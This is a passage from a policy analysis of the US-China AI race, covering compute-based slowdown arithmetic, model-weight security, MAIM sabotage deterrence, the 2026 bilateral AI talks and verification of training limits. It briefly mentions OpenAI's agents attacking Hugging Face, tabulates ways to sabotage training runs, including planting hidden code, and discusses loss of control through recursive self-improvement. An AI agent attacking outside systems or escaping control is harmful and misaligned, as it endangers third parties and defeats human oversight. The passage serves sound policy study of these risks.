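If China's speed does not change, Amodei's limit is correct, and China catches up after 18 months. If China slows by a quarter, the United States can gain one extra year, but not two, and stay ahead. So the limit is too strict if an American slowdown also slows China.

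Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if the worry is that China would go on to advance the frontier itself. Catching up with a leader is easier than keeping up the same speed without one, so the table's figures for China pulling far ahead are probably too pessimistic.

### Slowing down with more chips

In an analysis for Forethought, a research organisation, Avi Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. With more chips, a laboratory can run more experiments and more AI researchers at the same time. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so Parrack thinks 3.5 times the compute might make research only about 1.9 times as fast, if the two laboratories' models are equally capable.

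These two figures fit the rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute (the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9). The rule gives a rough estimate of how much compute an American laboratory could move out of research.

| Share of its compute that the American laboratory keeps in research | Its research compute compared with the Chinese laboratory's | Its research speed compared with the Chinese laboratory's |
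|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | The same | The same |

Parrack suggests either matching China's research speed or letting the lead keep growing by using about twice as much compute on research as China does. By the square-root rule, the first option would free 71% of the laboratory's compute for safety and security, and the second would free 43%.

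On these figures, the nine-month lead in the earlier example would barely shrink, because an American laboratory that researches 1.9 times as fast as its rival would still be 95% as fast as the rival after halving its speed.

But if American laboratories had a 1.9-fold advantage in speed, their lead should have grown by more than five months a year. Epoch AI's measurements since 2023 show no such growth, most likely because Chinese laboratories have made up the difference by following American ones. Parrack's argument therefore depends on how much of that benefit China would lose if American companies slowed down.

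### A follower with less to copy

ChinaTalk took up that question in December 2026. Its estimates imply that Chinese companies save about seven months by following American ones. Chinese developers benefit from distillation, cheaper training data and leaked ideas, some of which get out at parties in San Francisco. All of this comes from work that American companies have already done, so if they do less new work, Chinese companies have less to copy.

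The help also shrinks as China gets closer, because a developer three months behind has less to learn from the leader than one nine months behind. A developer that has caught up has to find the next improvement itself.

This would take time to slow China down. When an American slowdown began, Chinese developers would still have nine months of American progress to learn from, and could probably keep most of their speed until they had used it up. So in the earlier example, the fall in the American lead from nine months to three is more plausible than the later fall from three months ahead to three months behind.

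ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. One is to restrict what goes into research, by capping the compute that companies use or limiting how far AI can automate the work. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead this way but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the last. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute, the United States would lose 3.25 months of lead if it gave up half of its compute. If it gave up three-quarters, it would lose 6.5 months, which would reduce a nine-month lead to 2.5 months.

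In that calculation, the United States is delayed once and then progresses at its usual speed, provided its compute keeps growing. Under the square-root rule that fits Parrack's figures, the same three-quarters cut would halve research speed, and the delay would grow for as long as the cut lasted. The two approaches give similar results for a one-year slowdown but very different results for a four-year one.

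The other way is to let companies keep building models but make them test each one longer before release. Suppose fast-following puts China six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and American companies release each model six months later than they do now. Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the true gap would stay roughly the same and might even widen. The gap would look smaller, though, because the newest American models on the market would be older. That could alarm people in Washington who judge the race by public releases.

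Delayed releases are better for the US lead in AI than for safety. They give companies time to prevent misuse, but companies would still use each new model internally, so an incident like the one at OpenAI could happen during the delay. Limits on research address that danger directly, and ChinaTalk notes that a government could combine them with delayed releases.

Either policy would cost American companies revenue. ChinaTalk says the lost sales might not go to Chinese companies, and concludes that the United States could probably regulate without an agreement with China.

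### Time to secure the laboratories

Parrack's other argument for pacing is that it would give companies time to protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a trained model. A lead is worth little if China can take most of it overnight by stealing either. Citing a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, he writes that frontier companies are not on track to withstand attacks by a state and would probably need the government's help.

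The theft of an AI model would do more harm to the United States if its companies had slowed down. Suppose a theft erased a nine-month lead. If American companies at full speed did research 1.9 times as fast as China, and China could no longer copy anything, they would need about 19 months to rebuild the lead. At half speed they would never rebuild it. The security work should therefore come at the start of a slowdown, or before it.

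Pacing does not guarantee that companies will do this work. A company that has to cut its research could use the spare chips to serve more customers, which would earn it money but not improve security. The argument is much stronger for a policy that requires better protection than for one that only caps research.

### Ways the lead could still disappear

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not, since American companies compete with one another and competition law discourages them from combining. If pooling tripled the compute behind China's best project, the American laboratory's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to less than 1.2 times, and its advantage in research speed would almost vanish. Running at half speed would then shorten the lead by about five and a half months a year. If both countries pooled everything, the nine-to-one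 ratio would make American research about three times as fast, but that would require something like the forced merger in *AI 2027*.

Parrack also discusses the danger that export controls could fail. By the square-root rule, halving the compute advantage cuts the speed advantage by about 30%. NDTV reported in September that Beijing could answer tighter controls by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of Brookings added that American data centres rely on many Chinese components, and that stopping China from renting chips abroad would mean monitoring data centres in several countries. The November rule on overseas data centres shows that Washington is willing to try, but a slowdown that relied on the controls would be hard to sustain if they later weakened.

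Recursive self-improvement is the hardest danger to guard against, because it could make the loss of even a small lead permanent. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and running at half speed when China uses AI to double its usual speed. At those speeds, China would catch up in six months. If the United States took three months to notice and match China's speed, it would lose four and a half months of its lead. It could therefore safely have given up no more than half of its nine-month lead before China sped up.

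Three months may be optimistic. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. But China would need many chips to run enough AI systems as researchers to double its speed, and it is short of chips.

Parrack also asks what would happen if the United States lost its lead by accident. With nine times China's compute, it could still run about nine times as many AI workers if the two countries' models were equally good. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. The extra workers would help a great deal in defending computer networks against models of similar quality, but less if China's model could find weaknesses that the American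 ones missed.

### Whether China has to slow down too

Hal Brands of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote four days after Amodei's essay that if the United States is considering pausing or pacing AI development, it must also get serious about ensuring that China holds back in return. The title of his article, *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), suggests that he thinks the country can do both.

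Brands and ChinaTalk disagree less than they seem to if they have different lengths of slowdown in mind. The United States could probably work at half speed for several months without China's help and remain ahead. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, it would need China to slow down by a quarter to a half, either because it had less to copy or because Beijing agreed. For the many years that Lifland wants, an agreement is close to essential.

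Amodei's critics doubt that chip controls are the way to get a slowdown. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. The follower stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. The newspaper complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI accidents with Beijing.

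The complaint is reasonable, but fewer chips would still limit how fast the follower could advance, even if it were just as eager to. As Ding noted, however, export controls make China's cooperation harder to get. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told NDTV that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls. Giving them up would weaken the compute advantage that makes it feasible for the United States to slow down alone.

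### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, and argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

Karpf is especially critical of the plan for embedded evaluators, which Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires banks to accept supervisors, and banks that defy them risk heavy fines. Karpf thinks evaluators at AI companies would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the employees alongside them would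 eventually apply to work for the company. If they earned the same, the money would probably come from Anthropic's investors.

Karpf overstates how much Amodei trusts the industry. In the September essay, Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators. In November he proposed making that requirement part of a federal law, and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A law would address Karpf's point about force, but it would not settle who pays the evaluators or stop them from hoping for a job at the company they inspect.

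Parrack's plan works only if companies move chips from research to safety and keep them there, but each company would gain by quietly moving some back. An American company that did so could overtake its domestic rivals long before China caught up with any of them. Somebody outside the companies would therefore need the power to inspect how they use their chips and order them to stop moving chips back to research.

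## The proposal for an AI Manhattan Project, and the risk of sabotage

Some people want the US government to speed up AI development by taking a larger part in it. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people in every kind of thinking. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. According to MeriTalk, the AGI program was the top recommendation of the commission's 32. The commission also proposed a role for the Pentagon in the program.

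The commission justified its proposal by saying that the US and China were "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one critical technology to the next, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That is weak evidence of a race to AGI in particular. In The Obsolete Newsletter, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the commission for calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

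The evidence has not become much stronger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race nor public behaviour that suggests China is trying to get there first. A secret programme might show neither sign, but the commission did not need to assume one to recommend a sprint.

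A month after the proposal, Katzke and Futerman (2024) wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* that it had not yet had much influence on American policy. Two commissioners were still promoting the idea in an interview with Axios (2025) the following February. Trump's AI Action Plan that July also aimed to beat China, but it relied on private companies and lighter regulation.

### How a lead could provoke an attack

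A sprint might be dangerous long before it succeeded, because if a country seems about to gain permanent superiority, its rivals have a reason to stop it while they still can. This is an extreme form of the security dilemma, and AI makes it worse because governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could enter a crisis, each believing it was stronger and would win. If one of them also feared that AI could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, it might fire early, even if the fear was mistaken.

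In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose using this fear as a deterrent. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war.

1. A rival sees a country heading for superintelligence. If that country keeps control of the system, it could dominate everyone else. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either outcome threatens the rival's survival.
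2. The rival watches for warning signs, above all thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. Hendrycks expects this stage to last for months and to be visible to spies.
3. The rival threatens to disrupt the project, beginning with covert sabotage and moving up to open cyberattacks and physical strikes.
4. The leading country expects to lose the project if it continues, so it holds back or agrees to inspections.

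The leading projects are vulnerable now. Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) points out that the biggest data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax. The table combines the forms of attack listed in Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* with weaknesses that Delaney and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describe.

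| Attack | What it could do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a training run | Undo progress, or plant hidden code so that the army cannot trust the model | Developers can return to an earlier saved version |
| Malicious software that destroys hardware | Put data centres out of action | Machines differ, and operators can cut the power before the damage spreads |
| Secretly cutting cables or damaging grid connections | Interrupt training without revealing who did it | Developers can spread training over many sites |
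| Missile strikes on data centres | Destroy large numbers of chips | Strikes might miss too much of the hardware, and could start a war |

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that justify a sprint also make it self-defeating. They accept two of these beliefs for the sake of argument: that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, including the ability to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. In that case, China has as much reason to fear an American project as the United States has to fear a Chinese one. China might consider a limited attack on data centres less dangerous than waiting.

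They see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war:

- The rival does not realise what superintelligence could do. But then the rival is not racing, so the leader has no need to sprint.
- The leader hides its progress. This is unlikely to work, because the project would need enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many suppliers.
- The rival thinks it can still win. But then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

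A lead large enough to give the United States room for caution may provoke China to attack, while a lead small enough to reassure China leaves no such room. Spying creates a similar problem, because the theft of American models would shrink the lead, but preventing it would leave China with one less way to keep up without violence.

Katzke and Futerman dismiss the possibility of an unaware rival too quickly. The United States might sprint because it expected China to start racing later, or because it wanted to dominate. Katzke and Futerman exclude the desire to dominate by assuming that states seek only security.

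They are more convincing about loss of control. To be decisive, an American system would have to beat every other country's AI and armed forces. That would probably require American models to improve extremely fast, most likely through recursive self-improvement, and safety methods that worked on one model could fail on the next before anyone had time to replace them. The resulting system could also defeat the American military. Even if it obeyed orders, the few people giving them would have the same advantage over other Americans, which could end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

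Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think each country would rather hold back with its rival than win alone. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. It can expect to score 10*p* by holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing, so it should hold back if *p* is more than 1/9. On these numbers, even a weak inspection system could produce enough trust.

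The result depends heavily on the low score of 2 for winning alone. If a country scored winning alone at 9, it would hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that its rival would too. At 10 or above, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do. Pete Hegseth, who fears delay more than imperfect alignment, would presumably give winning alone a much higher score.

### If AI gives only a moderate advantage

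The argument is much weaker if AI improves armies gradually. Katzke and Futerman accept that other countries could then roughly keep up by developing and using AI themselves. That would give the leader little reason to rush and its rivals little reason to attack. The Soviet Union could tolerate a three-year American lead in hydrogen bombs partly because it could still retaliate with atomic bombs.

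But governments act on what they expect, and two governments may expect different things.

| | Rival expects a decisive advantage | Rival expects a moderate advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expects a decisive advantage** | The leader sprints and the rival may attack | The leader sprints without much risk of attack, but may lose control of its AI |
| **Leader expects a moderate advantage** | The leader has little reason to sprint, but the rival may attack anyway | Ordinary competition |

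The leading country could therefore be attacked over an advantage it did not expect to have. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo argues that Beijing's or Washington's belief that the other is ahead may matter more than how fast AI actually progresses. He warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where those companies get their most advanced chips, even if it would not otherwise have considered it.

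Moving slowly does not remove this danger, because if a leader pulled away gradually, its rivals could foresee the result and would have longer to intervene. Katzke and Futerman make this point in a footnote, though they think gradual gains would probably spread to other countries before any leader got decisively ahead.

The United States and China probably have different expectations of AI at present. Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, an American sprint might meet little resistance at first, and the main danger would be loss of control. But people in China could change their minds, and a public American crash programme would give them good reason to.

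### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

MIRI, a research institute that doubts MAIM would be stable, argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other in secret, and both continue, but more slowly. Katzke and Futerman cite a different war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Such games show how people reason about a race, but their outcomes depend on the rules and the players.

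The rival might also notice the danger too late. MIRI objects that fully automated research is a very late point to react, and that companies will approach it in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will do, and a foreign government knows less than they do. Even OpenAI's researchers missed the attack on Hugging Face at first, which supports this objection.

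Inspections would help, but MIRI sees a circular problem. The rival needs a credible threat to obtain inspections, and needs inspections to know when to carry it out. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. An earlier line would also delay many of the benefits of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that the threat worked, because nobody knows who would otherwise have tried. A vague threat can still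 deter, but the leader in AI could more easily cross the line by mistake.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise the harder problem that a country that gives in to the threat of sabotage is certain to lose its programme, while one that continues loses it only if the sabotage works. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the country down and steer it away from the riskiest methods. The objection is also weaker if the rival demands only an end to fully automated research, since the leader could keep developing AI in other ways.

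The rival may not feel threatened enough to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney are sceptical of the whole scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja report that the pair doubt either country could gain a decisive advantage while their AI is only months apart. A country that expects to catch up by quickly imitating the leading country or stealing its models has little reason to risk a war. Rendall and colleagues add that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. They think this could change if the leading country's AI was visibly improving itself, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

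Delaney gives rough probabilities for the main steps if the United States tries to build superintelligence alone. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance on China then delaying American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance on the United States then backing down. Together these imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works, and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which could lead to a wider war. The figures are guesses, and they suggest that nobody should rely on sabotage to keep a race safe.

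### How a rival's fear changes the value of a lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a wider gap lets the leader be more careful, but the followers cannot attack the leader. The six-month delay that Delaney estimates would erase most of an American lead of six to nine months. The delay would probably do less for safety than a planned slowdown of the same length, because American engineers would spend much of the time on repairs.

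Protecting models against theft would also make covert sabotage harder. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if sabotage became infeasible, a rival could deter the leader only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of security. That seems unwise because weak security also exposes dangerous models to criminals and other states. A government can instead secure its laboratories and give its rival another way to monitor them, such as inspections.

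A slowdown would calm a rival only if the rival could see it. A country that limited automated research in secret would give up part of its lead and still look threatening. Public limits that outsiders could check would be more reassuring, as would sharing safety methods, which Rendall and colleagues recommend. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it wanted to prevent Soviet accidents as well as its own.

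The measures that might produce the 12–24 month lead Anthropic wants would also remove China's main reasons to expect to catch up. If Beijing came to believe that such a lead would be permanent and decisive, the United States might have less time for caution than it would with a nine-month lead that Beijing expected to close.

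## The American–Chinese talks of 2026

If the United States and China slowed down together, each could be more careful without falling behind the other, and the size of the American lead would matter less. Their governments discussed AI several times in 2026. They agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to one American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither accepted a limit on how fast its companies develop AI.

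### The September agreement

Trump visited Beijing in May for the first of his three meetings with Xi Jinping in 2026. The two governments announced new channels for consultation, but specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much would come of them.

Official talks on AI began as part of the trade negotiations. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and the Americans proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

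When Xi visited Washington later that week, the governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions of the announcement. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council calls it AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. In a reply published by the Communist Party journal Qiushi (2026), China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

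Neither version defines "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. For example, it is unclear whether the United States would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

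In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to reduce shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They could do that without slowing AI development, which probably made the exchange easier to propose.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

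China's state news agency gave a more general account. In the passage quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that "AI remains under human control", but did not mention military decisions.

Even Bessent's account leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. In an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first spoke of "any military decisions", which could include a drone's choice of target, and then of not launching a "major military operation" without a person involved. Under the second version, an officer could order an attack and leave every later choice to machines.

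Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. An officer who approves every recommendation without checking it would still count as "involved" in the decision.

Beijing has been willing to make general commitments on military AI in writing. It issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting international governance of military AI, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad. The statement does not restrict China's army, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would sign a binding limit.

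It is unclear whether the next round of the AI dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper udn reported on 21 November that the governments had scheduled it for the 27th. But in December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear and that Bessent and He did not appear to have met about them in Shenzhen. The governments were still in contact, and officials held farm trade talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November (Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026)). Trump and Xi were expected to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

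| Subject | Evidence of agreement | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Statements by both governments | The agenda, and whether the November round took place |
| Channel for incidents | Statements by both governments | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
| Methods for testing models | Bessent's speech, as something he expected | Whether China agreed, and what each side would share |
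| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | Which decisions it covers, and what counts as involvement |
| Pace of AI development | None | Everything |

### What China says it wants

The accusation that an American slowdown is a way to contain China comes from Chinese experts and commentators. The Chinese government's statements about the talks are milder, and it complains mainly about technology restrictions. In November its ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should not stretch the idea of national security too far or put up technological barriers, according to El Balad. He wanted the UN to be the main place for governing technology. Kratsios had ruled out something close to this, so the two governments disagree about who should make the rules as well as what they should be.

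At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, senior Chinese advisers rejected the American companies' calls to slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked AI strategy institute, said that evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Neither man was announcing government policy.

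Gao would, however, restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This overlaps with Amodei's worry about recursive self-improvement, so the two sides may be closer to agreeing on a narrow limit than on a general slowdown. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross such a limit. A rule that took effect only after a model had crossed the limit could come too late.

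China already regulates recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI but has no comprehensive AI law. Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one. The existing rules show that the government is willing to restrict Chinese companies, but rules on deepfakes do not slow the training of frontier models.

### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

Chinese companies are trying to build more capable models. They have stayed within months of the American frontier, and some have rented or smuggled chips to do it. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) says the Chinese government has also spent a decade investing in its own chip supply. None of this shows that the government wants to reach superintelligence first, since a country that wanted only better factories and a modern army would also need good models and a secure supply of chips.

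Bessent says that China has ordered few Nvidia H200 chips because it is building its own. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would probably have bought all the H200s it could, unless it feared that they would make its companies dependent on Washington. The low demand suggests that Beijing cares more about independence than about speed in the next year or two. The other evidence against a race is Beijing's emphasis on wide adoption of AI and the lack of any visible national crash programme.

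Brundage and Werner judged in April 2025 that China's leaders did not yet see AI as a matter of survival for Communist Party rule. They thought that if this changed, China could build a 5 or 10 gigawatt data centre much faster than the United States could. Such a project would be a warning sign, though the data centre would be of little use without enough chips.

On balance, China is competing hard in AI, but there is little public evidence that its government is leading a race to superintelligence. If the United States based its policy on the assumption that such a race was under way, it could help start one.

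### How a limit looks from second place

Two limits that sound equally fair can affect the leader and the follower differently. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. If both countries agreed to develop AI at half speed, China would still be eight months of progress behind after a year. If they agreed that nobody would build a model more capable than today's best American one, China could catch up in eight months at its present speed. A Chinese negotiator would therefore prefer a cap on capability, while an American negotiator would prefer a limit on speed.

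China would do best in the AI race if the United States slowed down alone, which is why some Americans insist that China must hold back in return. But China also has reasons to want a joint limit. If an American company lost control of an AI system, the damage could reach China. Beijing now has no say in how careful American companies are, and a joint limit with inspections would give it some.

American actions make it hard for Beijing to see the talks as a search for joint restraint. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between competing and agreeing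 to keep people in charge of military operations, and there may be none. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants rules for accidents and war while it keeps trying to extend its lead.

In July, before the talks began, some Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). Sakharov thought Moscow would have been just as suspicious of American restraint over the hydrogen bomb.

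### Whether to get further ahead before making a deal

There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's view that China would cooperate more readily if the United States were further ahead. A country with little hope of winning the race has less to lose by giving it up, and a country far ahead can take more risks to get an agreement.

If both countries promised to develop AI at half speed, but China secretly continued at full speed and the United States took six months to notice, China would gain three months. An American lead of eight months would shrink to five, while a lead of two months would become a Chinese lead of one month. The United States can therefore accept weaker inspections when its lead is bigger.

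But the American lead means China needs stronger safeguards against cheating. If the United States cheated, its lead would grow from eight months to eleven, and China would have no lead of its own to absorb the loss. The further behind China starts, the more it has to fear that a breach would put the United States permanently out of reach.

Brundage and Werner think the United States should make a deal without waiting for a larger lead. They expect China to build very powerful AI eventually, regardless of export controls, so a lead only delays the time when both countries have it. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Party's rule, they might skip safety work or combine their companies' efforts into one national project. Brundage and Werner want the United States to reassure Beijing that it does not intend to destabilise the Chinese government, and to negotiate before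 China mobilises its whole industry for AI.

The reassurance they propose is weak because China cannot check a promise about American intentions any better than one about American training runs. They also treated a deal as urgent in April 2025, but China has still not visibly mobilised its industry in the way they feared, so the United States may have more time to negotiate than they thought.

The talks of 2026 offer some evidence about how a lead affects a government's motives. The Americans proposed the incident channel while they were ahead, so a lead does not stop a government from seeking modest agreements. But Trump said he was avoiding new guardrails because he wanted to keep the lead, which supports the view that a lead makes a government less interested in limits. Similarly, Truman had said that a plan for international control would end work on the hydrogen bomb, but no such plan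 followed while the United States was ahead.

The talks are less informative about China, the follower. China accepted an incident channel while several months behind the United States in AI, and by Bessent's account it agreed to the military understanding just after Washington had tightened chip limits. Both agreements required little of China. Nobody has asked it to accept a verified limit on training, so how it would respond is unknown, whatever the size of the American lead.

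Together, the two arguments favour seeking a limit when the lead is big enough for the United States to survive some cheating, but small enough for China to believe it still has a future in AI. In the formal models, too, a bargain can be easiest when the lead is moderate. A lead of six to nine months may be about right, which is a reason to propose a limit now and to doubt that a two-year lead would make China easier to persuade.

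### What verifying a limit on training would require

Game theory suggests that two rivals can sometimes keep each other to a slower pace if each quickly sees what the other is doing. Brundage and Werner expect the United States and China to check their commitments mainly by tracking the use of computing power. To check a limit on training, inspectors would need to do at least four things.

| Task | What exists today | What is missing |
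|---|---|---|
| Count each country's advanced chips | American export licences, and a licensing rule for some overseas data centres | Reliable counts of smuggled and Chinese-made chips, and a way for China to check American numbers |
| Tell training apart from serving customers | Outside evaluators with partial access to leading American companies | Similar access in China, and a method both governments trust |
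| Measure how capable the models are | Tests by companies, non-profit groups and government institutes | An agreed test that covers unreleased models |
| Report and investigate suspected breaches | An incident channel that the governments have announced | Agreed definitions, a duty to report and a right to inspect |

The second task is probably the hardest, because the two activities can look the same from outside a data centre, and inspectors who went inside might see a company's research secrets. A list of sites for inspectors would also help anyone planning sabotage, so a government that feared sabotage would have a reason to leave some off.

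The two countries could test ways of verifying a limit before agreeing to one. Brundage and Werner suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of the Cold War, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. For AI, each government could open one data centre to the other's inspectors and see whether they could detect a large training run hidden among ordinary work. If the inspectors failed, neither country would yet have slowed its AI development.

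The incident channel is a smaller place to start. Gong suggested in Hong Kong that the two sides agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. In the Chinese magazine Caixin (2026), Gilad Abiri, the law professor who criticised the Trump administration's "win first" approach, proposes talks on what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could have its own experts test the other country's released models, but not the unreleased ones, which matter most for recursive self-improvement.

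## When each strategy is rational, and how each could be judged

In each of the nine cases so far, someone with a lead in a powerful technology could try to keep it or give some of it up. The table compares these cases. The leaders in the formal models and in *AI 2027* are invented, so those two rows describe assumptions.

| Case | Who led, and by how much | What the lead was for | Decision | Result so far |
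|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950 | United States, four years ahead on the first atomic test | Military superiority, though its scientific advisers wanted to use it to hold back | Work on the bomb | First true hydrogen bombs in 1952 (American) and 1955 (Soviet) |
| Formal models | The most capable developer, by an assumed gap | Safety, profit or victory, depending on the model | None | No real outcome |
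| Chip export controls, from 2022 | United States, by months in models and more in compute | Staying as far ahead as possible | Limits on selling chips and equipment | Probably a few extra months of lead |
| Trump administration, from 2025 | United States, by about a year according to Trump | Dominance | Voluntary reviews and audits, no limit on speed | Still ahead, but the policy's share of the credit is unknown |
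| Anthropic's "2028" paper | United States, by a few months, which Anthropic thinks too few | "Breathing room" for democracies | Tighter rules on overseas data centres, with more before Congress | Too early to tell |
| *AI 2027* | OpenBrain, by two months over China | Victory in one ending, safety in the other | A six-to-four vote, once each way | Fiction |
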